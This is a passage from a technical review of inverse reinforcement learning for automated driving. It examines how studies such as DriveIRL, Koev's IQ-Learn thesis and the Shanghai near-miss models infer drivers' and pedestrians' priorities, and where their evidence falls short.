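Of these systems, only DriveIRL has results from a public road. After testing it in simulation and on private tracks, Phan-Minh and colleagues tested it on the Las Vegas Strip with a trained operator who could take over at any time. The route included heavy traffic, abrupt cut-ins and hotel pick-up zones. The operator had to take over in certain areas, such as construction zones and bus stops, regardless of how the planner was driving.

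Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover was mandatory.

The drop from two interventions to none may not be due to the filter. At the earlier rate, the car would have needed about 1.6 interventions in 6.9 miles, and a run with none would still happen about one time in five. The team's video clips also include a sharp cut-in that the planner failed to handle, and the operator had to take over.

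The drives show that a planner with an inferred score can work on a real vehicle, with real sensors and delays, in traffic that most research planners are never tested in. They can't establish a safety record, because the car drove itself for fewer than 16 miles, with an operator ready to prevent any crash, and even poor human drivers usually go thousands of miles between collisions. No drives tested IDM or hand-tuned weights for comparison. There is therefore essentially no evidence on whether inferred objectives make vehicles safer on public roads.

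### Pedestrians in the tests

People on foot hardly figure in these results, and in two of the studies they don't figure at all.

| Study | Test | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 33 single cars and 83 pairs of cars at roundabouts | None among the modelled road users |
| Siebinga and colleagues | 3,279 motorway lane changes | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 2,246 urban scenes | Included as a type of road user, number not reported |
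| Phan-Minh and colleagues | 3,000 simulated scenarios and drives on the Strip | Present in the data, number not reported |
| Jiang and colleagues | NAVSIM's hard scenes | No separate score for pedestrians |

The collision rate in the DriveIRL simulations counted only collisions with vehicles in front of the car. Hitting a pedestrian would not have raised it, though another part of the safety score, such as the minimum time to collision, might have reflected the event. The ablations used the same measure, so the large effect of the time-to-collision feature was on collisions with vehicles.

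DriveIRL also predicted that each pedestrian would continue in a straight line at their current speed. That is a reasonable guess over a second or two for somebody already walking across the road. But somebody waiting at the kerb has a speed of zero, so DriveIRL predicted that they would stay there, and its time-to-collision feature registered no danger from them, however close the car was going to pass. A human driver in the recordings may well have slowed down for the same pedestrian, perhaps after seeing them look up from a phone. The recordings would include the braking, but DriveIRL had no feature that could connect it to the person at the kerb.

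## How drivers' priority for pedestrians is inferred from their behaviour

A driver who brakes for somebody at the kerb gives up a little time and comfort for that person's safety. IRL can estimate how much, provided the designer supplies one feature for the pedestrian and another for what the driver gives up. A driver's *priority for pedestrians* here means how much of the other feature the driver accepts in return for one unit less of the pedestrian feature. In the crosswalk example, with weights of 2 on proximity and 0.5 on delay, the rate was 4 seconds of delay per unit of proximity.

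### What the exchange rate depends on

The rate of 4 seconds per unit depends on the scale used to measure proximity. If the designer had measured proximity from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, the same recordings would give a weight of 4 and a rate of 8 seconds per unit. To compare two studies, one has to convert their weights into a concrete trade-off, such as the longest delay at which drivers would still rather stop than slow and pass. In the example, that delay is 5 seconds on either scale, because slowing and passing carries a penalty of 2.5 and stopping carries a penalty of 0.5 for each second.

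The choice of features matters more, and no conversion can correct it. For example, drivers may also dislike braking, which could be represented by a feature that scores 2 for stopping, 1 for slowing and 0 for keeping speed. If delay keeps its weight of 0.5, proximity has a weight of 3 and braking has a weight of 1, the three costs rise from 2, 2.5 and 4 to 4, 4.5 and 6. Because each cost rises by 2, the probabilities don't change, and the new weights fit the recordings as well as the old ones. The exchange rate, however, is now 6 seconds of delay per unit of proximity. If these drivers do dislike braking, a designer who leaves it out will underestimate how much they care about the pedestrian.

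This example is a small and fairly typical case of the identifiability problem. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because every unit of proximity avoided takes a unit of braking. The designer would need encounters in which proximity and braking vary independently, for instance where a driver could give the pedestrian room by steering.

A weight also differs from a hard constraint because a large enough cost elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose the pedestrian uses a walking frame, and waiting for them takes 6 seconds instead of 4. The cost of stopping rises to 3.0, while the cost of slowing and passing stays at 2.5, so a planner with these weights passes in front of the person least able to hurry. A hard constraint, such as DriveIRL's safety filter, applies however long the wait is.

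A legal duty to yield typically applies at particular places, such as marked crossings, and doesn't weaken because the driver is running late. Drivers who stop at a zebra crossing may do so out of concern, habit or fear of a fine. These motives look the same in a recording, and IRL combines them into one weight. Signs probably matter too. *Guidelines for Safer Pedestrian Crossings*, a study of intersections without traffic lights, reports a strong correlation between driver yielding and signs that indicate a crossing. The correlation does not prove that signs make drivers yield, since authorities may have put signs where drivers already tended to yield. Either way, a weight fitted at well-signed crossings could overstate the priority the same drivers give pedestrians elsewhere.

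### Slowing down for pedestrians who might appear

Drivers take some precautions for pedestrians even when none are in sight. Shimosaka, Kaneko and Nishi (2014), in *Modeling risk anticipation and defensive driving on residential roads*, studied how drivers slow down before places where somebody could run out. They were concerned that automatic emergency braking can detect a pedestrian correctly and still have too little road left to stop.

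Suppose a child runs out 10 metres ahead of a car, the driver takes one second to react, and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 20 km/h, the car stops in about 8 metres. From 30 km/h, it travels more than 8 metres before braking begins and hits the child at about 24 km/h. An automated system reacts faster than a person, but speed would make a similar difference if the child ran out closer to the car.

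Shimosaka and colleagues used data from real driving on more than 20 kilometres of residential roads. Their reward features described the road, including corners, barrier lines and speed limits. They chose IRL over hidden Markov models, a standard statistical method for predicting sequences, because IRL pairs the inferred reward with a planner that looks ahead. A driver who wants to take a corner slowly has to ease off the accelerator well before it, and a planner can work that out from the reward. They report that the method produced precise models of defensive driving, and that comparing expert with inexperienced drivers helped identify which factors matter.

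This approach fills a gap in DriveIRL, whose features registered no danger from a person standing still at the kerb. With a weight on corners, a planner can slow down without detecting anybody. But the weight doesn't show whom the driver slowed for, because people also slow down before a blind corner for cars, cyclists and the bend itself, and the recorded braking is the same in every case. The weight therefore measures caution that benefits pedestrians, which isn't quite the same as a priority for pedestrians. The test also covered only the prediction of drivers' braking and did not measure how many collisions with pedestrians such braking would prevent.

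A single weight on corners is also limiting because the same driver may take a corner differently at night or in the rain. *Fine-Grained Driving Behavior Prediction via Context-Aware Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with a reward that depends on weather, time of day, road width and traffic direction. The reward is *multilinear*, meaning that in any fixed context it is a weighted sum of road features, with weights that shift in proportion to the context variables. All contexts share one set of parameters, so data from dry evenings can inform predictions for wet ones. The paper reports accurate long-term predictions of defensive driving on 141 kilometres of real driving, including in situations absent from the training data.

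If the weights change with context, so does the exchange rate. A designer who fits a single rate to the whole dataset gets an average that depends on the mix of conditions in the data, such as the number of rainy nights.

### A virtual car and a real pedestrian

Studies with a pedestrian in the scene are harder to run because researchers can't ask a volunteer to step in front of real traffic. Orfanou, Toettel and colleagues (2022) used data from a virtual-reality experiment in Karlsruhe for *Identifying the Automated Vehicle's Driving Policy in the Vicinity of Pedestrians*. A person wearing a headset stood at the roadside and wanted to cross while a simulated car approached from the left. In some runs a human drove the car with a steering wheel and pedals, and in others an automated driving function controlled it.

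The team in Athens fitted a maximum-entropy IRL model with 12 possible states, which combined two levels of car speed, two levels of the difference in speed between the car and the pedestrian, and three levels of the distance between them. The car could hold its speed, accelerate smoothly or harshly, or brake smoothly or harshly, with a threshold of 1.57 metres per second squared separating smooth from harsh.

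The fitted reward was higher when the car was slow than when it was fast. It was highest when the gap was between about 20 and 33 metres, and lowest when the gap was under 12 metres. It was also higher when the car was much faster than the pedestrian. Orfanou and colleagues concluded that drivers slow down near a pedestrian but prefer keeping a reasonable speed to braking as hard as they can.

The first half of that conclusion is believable and unsurprising, but the second half is shakier. Braking was one of the actions and had no weight in the reward, so the claim about maximum braking depends on the speed-difference feature, which nearly duplicates the car's speed. While the pedestrian stands at the kerb, the speed difference equals the car's speed, and the boundaries between the two features' levels are almost identical (10.6 and 10.5, apparently in km/h, although the table is labelled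 in metres per second). A car approaching a waiting pedestrian at 15 km/h is therefore in the upper level of both features, with one weight counting against its speed and the other in favour. Only the sum of the two weights affects the model's predictions in such cases, so interpreting either one as a preference is risky.

In half of the measurements the car was moving at about 2 km/h or less, so many of them probably describe a car that had already yielded. The team classed braking harder than 9 metres per second squared as emergency braking and excluded it. They do not report how many people took part or what share of the approaches a human drove. The reward has no feature for delay, so it can't be used to calculate how many seconds a driver would give up for a pedestrian.

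In follow-up work, Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis used a Level 4 automated vehicle as the demonstrator, which needs no human driver under the conditions it was designed for. Their paper, *Modelling the Behaviour of Automated Vehicles when Interacting with Pedestrians in Jaywalking*, described each moment by time to collision alone and found that the reward rose as that time grew. Their conference slides, *Modelling the behaviour of automated vehicles when interacting with jaywalkers* (2023), give a version with three levels of danger, based on speed, distance and time to collision. The fitted rewards were 0.66 for "critical" states, 1.02 for "unsafe" ones and 3.64 for "safe" ones.

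The selection of data explains much of these figures, so they are not a reliable measure of a preference for safety. The experimenters recorded 87 encounters, but the final dataset has 50, and the pedestrian crossed first in all of them. An algorithm trained only on cars giving way will infer a reward for giving way. The demonstrator was also an automated driving function, so IRL approximately recovered preferences that its programmers had built in. That may be useful for checking a competitor's vehicle, but it is not evidence of how human drivers treat pedestrians.

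### Marked crossings and everywhere else

*Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) uses IRL to estimate separate utility functions for the driver and the pedestrian from real encounters on the road. It compares designated crossings, such as zebra crossings, with undesignated ones, which have no markings.

At designated crossings, the important features were whether the pedestrian paused, changes in acceleration, and the time gap between the two road users. At undesignated crossings, they were distance and whether the driver and pedestrian looked at each other. Noonan and colleagues interpret this as a greater reliance on non-verbal cues where the environment gives the pedestrian less protection. The finding fits an earlier study by the same group at the MIT AgeLab, *Interdependence of driver and pedestrian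 behavior in naturalistic roadway behavior*, which describes drivers and pedestrians at undesignated crossings as mutually dependent, with each guiding what the other does.

These results cast doubt on using a single weight for pedestrians. If drivers respond to a time gap in one place and to eye contact in another, a planner with only a distance feature will get at least one kind of crossing wrong. The algorithm would attribute the effect of eye contact to distance, much as the missing braking feature distorted the crosswalk example. Gaze is also hard to use in a driverless car, because its cameras may detect that a pedestrian is looking, but there is no driver to make eye contact with.

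A feature can be important for predicting what a driver will do without revealing how much the driver cares. For example, drivers may take a pause as permission to go, so a pedestrian who hesitates out of fear would lose priority. A planner that learned this rule faithfully would drive like the people in the recordings and be least accommodating to the most timid pedestrians. Whether a vehicle should copy this habit is a moral question that can't be settled from the utility functions.

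### Drivers who disagree

So far, each fitted reward has described drivers as if they all wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that half of the drivers always yield to a waiting pedestrian and half never do. In a maximum-entropy model with two candidates, the probability of yielding is

P(yield) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(cost of yielding − cost of going)).

Drivers yielded in half of the recorded encounters, so the best fit has P = 0.5, which requires the penalties for yielding and driving on to be equal. If yielding takes 4 seconds and driving on adds 2 units of proximity, the inferred exchange rate is 2 seconds per unit. At that rate a driver would be indifferent between stopping and driving on, although no driver in the data was.

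If the delay from yielding instead varies from 1 to 10 seconds across encounters, half of the drivers still yield at every delay and the other half never yield. To reproduce this constant share, the model has to make the two costs equal at both 1 second and 10 seconds, which is possible only if both weights are zero. The fitted weights then imply that drivers care about neither time nor pedestrians, although half of them yield even when it delays them by 10 seconds.

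A planner built on this reward has no sensible way to decide whether to yield. If it samples its action according to the probabilities, it yields to about half of pedestrians. This is worse for everybody than driving like either group of drivers, because pedestrians cannot learn what to expect. If it takes the most probable action, a minor feature such as a slight preference for smoothness breaks the tie.

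The usual remedy is a *mixture model*. Koev (2026) describes the standard form, multi-intent IRL, in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. It assumes that the data come from K types of driver, each with its own reward function, and that each recorded trajectory belongs to one unobserved type. The algorithm searches for the reward functions and the assignment of trajectories to types that together make the recorded data most probable.

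*Expectation-maximisation* is a common way to infer the rewards of different types of driver. The algorithm starts with a guess at each type's reward. It calculates how probable each trajectory is under each type, refits each type's reward with most weight on the trajectories that probably belong to that type, and repeats. If the current guess has two equally common types, one yielding 90% of the time and the other 10%, a driver who yields once has a 90% chance of belonging to the first type, and a driver who yields three times out of three has a 99.9% chance.

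That calculation needs several encounters with the same driver. With one encounter each, a mixture of the two types predicts yielding half of the time, and so does a single type of driver who yields at random, so we cannot distinguish them from yielding decisions alone, however many drivers we observe. With two encounters per driver, they are easy to distinguish, because the mixture predicts the same choice both times for 82% of drivers and the single type predicts it for 50%. Drone recordings like those of the German motorways rarely include a second encounter, because they follow a car only while it stays in view. How early or smoothly a driver brakes can give the algorithm further clues, but only if the designer included features for it.

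Drivers can behave differently even when they share the same values. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) simulates drivers and pedestrians with limits on what they can see and how they can move. A driver who sees a pedestrian late may fail to yield despite giving pedestrians as much priority as other drivers do. A mixture model without such limits would probably assign that driver to an inconsiderate type.

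Koev points out that even a successful mixture model returns several rewards with no way to decide which one the car should use. If the rewards are deep networks, the driver types may also be uninterpretable artefacts of the clustering. Some other methods rank demonstrations from good to bad, but Koev objects that mixed driving data come without such rankings and that different styles reflect legitimate preferences, not errors. The last point seems right for a preferred cruising speed, but it is much less convincing for a driver who never stops for pedestrians.

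### Turning priority into an angle

If somebody has to choose which kind of driver the car should resemble, it helps to have a dial. *Social value orientation* (SVO), a concept from social psychology, describes how much a person values other people's outcomes relative to their own. It expresses this as an angle φ:

total utility = cos φ × own utility + sin φ × the other's utility.

At 0° only the person's own outcome counts, at 90° only the other's, and at 45° both count equally. The angle is another way to express the exchange rate, since one unit of the other's utility is worth tan φ units of one's own, or 0.58 at 30°, 1 at 45° and 5.7 at 80°. It also has the same problem of scale, because 45° means equal concern only if the driver's time and the pedestrian's interests are measured in comparable units.

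Earlier researchers had used IRL to estimate surrounding drivers' social value orientation (SVO) angles and predict their behaviour. In *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, Crosato, Wei and colleagues chose the angle themselves and trained a simulated car using ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. The car gained 30 points for reaching its goal, lost 30 for hitting the pedestrian, and earned more for driving faster. The pedestrian's part of the reward was their walking speed, counted only while they crossed in front of the car. The team trained nine policies, from 0° to 80° in steps of 10°, and tested each in 100 episodes in which the pedestrian usually wanted to cross.

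None of the nine policies hit the pedestrian. As the angle rose, the car generally kept a greater minimum distance and took longer to reach its goal, but these changes were very uneven. Below about 30°, the car's behaviour hardly changed, and it tended to go before the pedestrian could start crossing. At 50°, both the car and the simulated pedestrian hesitated, and they sometimes reached an impasse. Beyond 60°, the average trip became quicker again.

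That hesitation is relevant when the data mix drivers who yield with drivers who go. A compromise between the two gives an intermediate priority for pedestrians, and in this simulation intermediate values made the car's behaviour most confusing. Averaging drivers whose habits are each clear may therefore produce bad driving, even if the average priority looks reasonable.

### Koev's designer-chosen target

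In Koev's version of IRL, the designer chooses an angle, and the algorithm searches for a reward that explains the mixed demonstrations while favouring that angle.

The starting point is IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns a single function, Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*. The reward then follows by subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the state that comes next, calculated from the same Q, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The method therefore needs neither a separate reward network nor the adversarial contest that GAIL relies on.

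Koev then writes down two scores for every step in the demonstrations. The individual score covers the car's own progress, speed, collisions and arrival. The social score is positive when the car slows or stops near the intersection while others approach, and negative when it forces another vehicle to brake. The target reward is cos α × individual score + sin α × social score, with α set by the designer. Training minimises the usual IQ-Learn loss plus a penalty:

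penalty = average of (r − λ × target reward)².

The IQ-Learn loss moves the reward towards one that explains the drivers' behaviour, while the penalty moves it towards the designer's target. Koev describes λ as the strength of the penalty, with λ = 0 giving plain IQ-Learn. In the formula as written, however, λ scales the target, so setting λ to zero leaves a penalty that moves rewards towards zero.

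Koev trained three artificial experts at 0° (egoistic), 45° (prosocial) and 90° (altruistic) and pooled equal amounts of their driving to produce mixed demonstrations. Koev then ran three tests of the method.

The first environment was a 5 × 5 grid where the car's path crosses that of one other vehicle. Without the social term, the learner waited four steps until the other vehicle had cleared the crossing. With the term, it drove straight through at a target of 0°, waited one step at 45°, and waited four steps at 90°, the same as without the term.

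The second test used a 7 × 7 grid with randomly arriving traffic. Without a target, the learner stopped before the intersection and never crossed, even when the road was empty. With a target of 0°, the car rushed through regardless of traffic. At 45°, it stopped when cross-traffic was one cell away and sometimes crossed when traffic was further off. At 90°, it again never crossed. The learner with no target therefore behaved like one extreme, rather than the fifty-fifty average found in the simple two-choice calculation. This is another way a single reward can misdescribe a mixed population.

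The third test was a simulated four-way intersection with continuous motion, no traffic lights and a 20-second limit. The results are averages over five random seeds:

| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic expert | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Learned, target 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Prosocial expert | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Learned, target 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Altruistic expert | 29% | 0% | 71% |
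| Learned, target 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |
| Learned, no target | 18% | 24% | 58% |

Setting the target angle to 0°, 45° or 90° produced three distinct kinds of driving from one set of demonstrations. Koev measured the angles of the finished policies from the scores they collected, and these were 0°, 30° and 131° respectively. An angle above 90° means that the car's own score was negative, and the car with the 131° angle stood still 71% of the time.

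Koev treats the prosocial learner's collision rate, 23% against 25% for its expert, as evidence that it learned caution from the whole dataset. The spreads are 2.5 and 1.5 points, so the difference could be noise. The drop from the egoistic learner's 29% to the prosocial learner's 23% is larger, but the prosocial learner also completed fewer trips. Per successful arrival, the egoistic learner had 0.53 collisions and the prosocial one 0.50, hardly any improvement. Both did better than the learner with no target, which had 0.76.

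The artificial experts are a more basic limitation, and Koev calls them the biggest one. All three crashed in at least a quarter of their trips, and the altruistic expert never arrived. They were also trained on the same individual and social scores that later defined the target. When the designer set the angle to 45°, the penalty pulled the learner towards the formula that had produced a third of the demonstrations. This is a fair test of the mechanism because the right answer is known. Nobody has such a formula for human drivers, so the penalty could pull the learner towards behaviour that no driver in the data showed.

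The social score also counts only vehicles, and Koev acknowledges that it omits pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. The experiments therefore show only that a designer can steer how a car treats other cars. Extending the result to pedestrians is still conjecture, though a fairly natural one. Koev had also planned to include malicious drivers but ran out of time.

### What is still learned from humans

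In Koev's account, the vehicle learns the physical skill of driving from the data and gets its social intent from the designer. If that division held for recordings of human drivers, the car would still learn from them how traffic moves, how quickly a car can sensibly slow down and which gaps are passable. But the designer would decide how long it waits for somebody at the kerb, so one could hardly say that the car had learned its priority for pedestrians from human drivers.

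Drivers' skill and their priorities are unlikely to separate cleanly near pedestrians. When Shimosaka and colleagues' drivers slowed before a corner, their timing reflected skill and their willingness to lose time reflected priority, but the recording contains one speed profile for both. A designer who increases the priority given to pedestrians may get a car that is set to yield but brakes as late as the drivers who weren't planning to.

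Designers also make choices when priority is inferred from behaviour. They decided that the collision feature in the Waymo planner would treat a person like a car, and they kept only the virtual encounters in which the pedestrian crossed first. These decisions shaped the inferred priority but are hard to spot in the finished weights. An explicit angle at least gives a regulator a specific choice to ask about. Koev argues that the chosen angle documents the intention and the measured angle lets others verify it. This check is limited because the measured angle uses the designer's own scores. A measured angle of 30° is reasonably close to the target of 45°, but it does not reflect the fact that the car crashed on 23% of its trips.

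Recordings of human drivers could still help designers choose a target, because they show how much priority pedestrians currently get at different kinds of crossing, and so what a pedestrian is likely to expect from an approaching car. Koev proposes accounting for pedestrians through a separate social term for vulnerable road users, with a weight that anyone can inspect. The designer could set that weight by hand or derive it from how drivers yield in real traffic. To derive it, the designer would have to decide which drivers to count, since the recordings include some who wait for everyone and some who never stop.

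## Learning from near misses between pedestrians and vehicles

Recordings of ordinary yielding show how drivers and pedestrians act with several seconds to spare, but not how they would act with one second left. Crashes would show more, but they are too rare at any one place to train a model on. Near misses are more common than crashes, and because at least one party had to act to avoid an imminent collision, recordings of them contain the hard braking, swerving, running and stepping back that ordinary encounters lack. A near miss still isn't quite an emergency, because somebody usually found an action that left everyone unhurt.

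Near misses are also fairly common. Miovision's *CAA Intersection Safety Labs* (2025), which used video of millions of pedestrians and cyclists, found that 1 in 770 pedestrians was in a near miss of high or critical risk. At that rate, an intersection with 5,000 pedestrians a day would have six or seven of these near misses daily. "High" means that a collision would have had at least a 40% chance of causing serious injury, and "critical" means at least 85%. The rating depends on the kinetic energy of the possible impact, so it reflects how bad the collision would have been more than how close the vehicle and pedestrian came to colliding.

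### From video to a measured near miss

Finding near misses in video starts with a detection program that marks every person and vehicle in each frame. A tracking program then links these marks across frames into paths. Kalambay used YOLOv4 for detection and DeepSORT for tracking in a study of pedestrian safety at a signalised intersection and at one with flashing beacons. After converting the paths from pixels to metres, the software can search them for road users who came dangerously close to each other.

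Time to collision is the usual measure of danger during the encounter. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 20 metres from a pedestrian standing in its lane, the time to collision is 2 seconds. The value changes from frame to frame, and researchers often use the lowest.

*Post-encroachment time* (PET), calculated after an encounter, is the time between one road user leaving the spot where the two paths cross and the other arriving there. If the pedestrian leaves that spot 3.0 seconds into the clip and the car reaches it at 3.8 seconds, the PET is 0.8 seconds.

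The two measures can give conflicting results for the same encounter. If a driver notices a pedestrian late, stops a metre short, and drives on five seconds after the pedestrian has gone, the PET is over 5 seconds, which suggests little danger, although the time to collision may have fallen below 1 second. When a pedestrian walks close behind a passing car, the PET is short even though the two were not on course to collide.

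Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, point out that time-to-collision calculations typically assume straight paths and constant speed. This is a serious weakness at intersections. In Miovision's data, 55% of the serious near misses with pedestrians involved a vehicle turning right and 34% involved one turning left. A car beginning a right turn still points across the intersection, so a straight-line forecast doesn't predict a collision with a pedestrian on the crossing around the corner. Pu and colleagues instead fit a circular arc through three successive vehicle positions and a curve to the pedestrian's path, then calculate how long the vehicle would take to reach the predicted collision point along its arc.

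They applied this measure to Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 eleven-second clips from six US cities. They kept pairs whose paths crossed and whose curved time to collision stayed below 5 seconds for at least one second. That left 411 encounters with the car carrying the sensors and 2,404 with other vehicles, each with about 2.2 seconds of data.

Both filters affect what a model can learn. Five seconds is a generous limit, since a car at 50 km/h is then nearly 70 metres away, so some of these "safety-critical" encounters were probably unremarkable. The requirement that the paths cross also excludes a pedestrian who stepped back and let the car go, if the clip ended before they crossed, even though stepping back is one of the clearest ways to avoid a collision.

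Real emergency manoeuvres are even scarcer. *How Do Human-Driven Vehicles Avoid Pedestrians in Interactive Environments?* selected 98 of 1,274 recorded encounters, each with a single pedestrian crossing. The driver braked severely in 16 of the 98 (16.3%) and did not slow down in 38.8%.

### Inferring the pedestrian's reward alone

Researchers at the University of British Columbia have used near misses at a congested intersection in Shanghai to infer what the people involved were trying to do. Nasernejad's thesis, *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms* (2021), developed two kinds of model. In the simpler, single-agent model, only the pedestrian makes decisions and the vehicle follows its recorded path.

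Its reward comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating a curve or surface without choosing its shape in advance. The method assumes that similar situations have similar rewards. A common formula for the similarity of two situations is

similarity = exp(−difference² ÷ (2 × length scale²)),

where the length scale sets how quickly the similarity fades. Suppose the only estimate so far is a reward of −2 for being 1 metre from a moving car, the length scale is 1 metre, and the default reward is zero. A position 2 metres from the car differs by 1 metre, so its similarity is 0.61 and its estimated reward is −1.2. At 4 metres the similarity is only 0.01, and the estimate is almost zero. The penalty therefore fades along a curve that nobody had to write down. With several features, the same calculation can also capture how distance and speed combine, as a deep reward does.

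IRL adjusts the estimated rewards until the recorded movements become probable. The 2023 review *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* describes models of pedestrian and vehicle movement whose IRL rewards use forward and sideways distance and the differences in heading and speed. Nasernejad then trained a simulated pedestrian on the inferred reward with *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. The last step is to place the simulated pedestrian in a recorded near miss and compare its path with the real pedestrian's.

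This comparison is limited because the vehicle repeats its recorded motion and can't react to the simulated pedestrian. If the simulated pedestrian hesitates where the real one ran, the vehicle continues as though the pedestrian had run, but a real driver might have braked in response to the hesitation. DriveIRL's simulated tests had the same problem, because the planner drove among road users who couldn't react to it.

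### Inferring both rewards at once

The multi-agent model treats the encounter as a *Markov game*, which extends a Markov decision process to several decision-makers. Each has their own reward, and the next state depends on all their actions. Nasernejad fitted the model with multi-agent adversarial IRL, which gives the pedestrian and the driver a policy and a discriminator each. As in GAIL, each policy learns to produce actions that its discriminator cannot distinguish from the recorded ones. But both policies run together in every simulated encounter, so a change in one changes what the other has to respond to.

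The discriminator has a particular form, which is what allows researchers to recover a reward from it:

D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + π).

Here D is the estimated probability that an action came from the recordings, π is the probability the current policy gives to that action, and f is a score the discriminator learns. Suppose the simulated pedestrian steps back 10% of the time in some situation, and f for stepping back is −1. Then exp(f) is 0.37 and D is 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.10), or 0.79. Stepping back is therefore more typical of real pedestrians than of the simulated one. The policy's reward for it is f − ln π, which is 1.3, so the simulated pedestrian learns to step back more often. When it does so 37% of the time, D is one half and the reward is zero. The score f then contains the inferred reward.

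To work with two people, the method needs an assumption about how each responds to the other. The best-known assumption is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither party could do better by changing their behaviour while the other's stays the same. Multi-agent adversarial IRL, as Yu, Song and Ermon formulated it in 2019, uses a softer version in which each party chooses better responses more often than worse ones. This version is the multi-agent counterpart of the maximum-entropy model.

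Training two policies against two discriminators is also less stable than training one of each. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that each road user's behaviour depends heavily on the vehicles around it, which makes the discriminator's feedback noisy and unreliable.

### What the Shanghai studies found

Nasernejad reports that the models predicted pedestrians' paths, swerves and changes of speed with high accuracy. Nasernejad, Sayed and Alsaleh (2022) found that the multi-agent model predicted behaviour, evasive actions and post-encroachment time (PET) better than a single-agent baseline.

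Andrade Lanzaro, in the same research group, ran a parallel project on motorcyclists and pedestrians. In *Can motorcyclist behavior in traffic conflicts be modeled?* (2021), only the motorcyclist learned, and the predicted PETs correlated well with those measured at the site. This is limited evidence that the predictions were accurate, because the correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were half a second too long. Half a second is a large error when the real PET is around one second.

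His thesis, *Modelling motorcyclist-pedestrian interactions using inverse reinforcement learning*, compares both families and finds their PET predictions reasonably accurate. The multi-agent model predicted paths and evasive actions better. Lanzaro, Sayed and Alsaleh (2022) report the same advantage over a Gaussian-process model in *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses*.

Modelling both parties plausibly helps, since both react, but some of the improvement may come from how the models learn their reward. The single-agent models use a Gaussian process, while the multi-agent ones use an adversarial neural network. Nasernejad credits the network's highly non-linear reward with capturing more complex behaviour. An adversarial model with only one learner would separate the two explanations. The studies also share a research group, a method and a city, so their agreement is a weak independent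 check.

### Four cities

*Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* (2024) applied multi-agent adversarial IRL to encounters between autonomous vehicles and pedestrians in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Competition between vehicles and pedestrians varied considerably, and was highest in Las Vegas and lowest in Singapore. In the study, yielding to pedestrians was associated with less competition.

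If this holds up, a reward fitted in one city could be wrong in another. A car using a reward fitted in Las Vegas might drive through gaps that pedestrians in Singapore expect it to leave open. But the difference between cities could also come from the roads. Wide streets and fast traffic make encounters look competitive even if people are equally considerate everywhere.

It is also unclear how much the study reveals about automated driving. It cites nuPlan, the dataset whose Las Vegas recordings DriveIRL used as examples of human driving. If the study's encounters come from nuPlan, at least some of its "autonomous vehicles" were sensor-equipped cars driven by people. Pu and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness, because their "automated vehicle" is the car that collected the data, which they suggest pedestrians may recognise by its sensors.

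### Do drivers and pedestrians play an equilibrium?

*Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory test of the equilibrium assumption by researchers at the University of Leeds. They connected a driving simulator to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a projected street. Each of 32 driver-pedestrian pairs completed 40 encounters, half at zebra crossings and half at unmarked ones, with five different time gaps. The researchers asked both participants to imagine they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

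Behavior varied widely between pairs. At the zebra crossings, nine of the 32 pedestrians went first every time, however short the gap. At the unmarked crossings, three never went first.

Kalantari and colleagues fitted five models to these choices. Two used a Nash equilibrium, and two used the same payoffs but replaced the equilibrium with repeated guessing, in which each person keeps revising a guess about what the other will do. The fifth was a simple statistical formula based on the time gap and how long the pedestrian had waited. The best guessing model's error was 70% lower than the baseline Nash model's at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones. The simple formula came second, although it doesn't represent the driver's decisions.

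A small example shows why the equilibrium models struggled. Suppose a driver loses 2 points by waiting and 10 if both parties go at once, and loses nothing by passing while the pedestrian waits. In a *mixed* equilibrium, where both sides choose at random, the pedestrian's probability of going, *p*, must leave the driver indifferent:

2 = 10 × *p*, so *p* = 0.2.

If the driver is in more of a hurry and loses 4 points by waiting, *p* rises to 0.4. The model therefore predicts that pedestrians step out more often in front of impatient drivers. The pedestrian's own hurry has no effect on *p*. Kalantari and colleagues call this dependence on the other party's payoffs an inherent limitation of the mixed equilibrium.

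Their title claims somewhat more than the experiment shows. The same game has another equilibrium in which the pedestrian always goes and the driver always waits. This equilibrium describes the zebra crossings rather well, because every pedestrian there went first once the gap was longer than 3 seconds. The researchers also fitted the parameters separately to each pair, so the 70% measures how well the model can describe these people, not how well it would predict new ones. The result at unmarked crossings is harder to dismiss, because one set of payoffs gave the worst fit of all when the researchers solved for a mixed equilibrium and the best when they used repeated guessing.

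The finding is stronger evidence against strict optimality than against the softer equilibrium used in multi-agent adversarial IRL. Kalantari and colleagues cite Alsaleh and Sayed's study of cyclists and pedestrians, in which this kind of softer equilibrium predicted people's paths better than a Nash equilibrium did.

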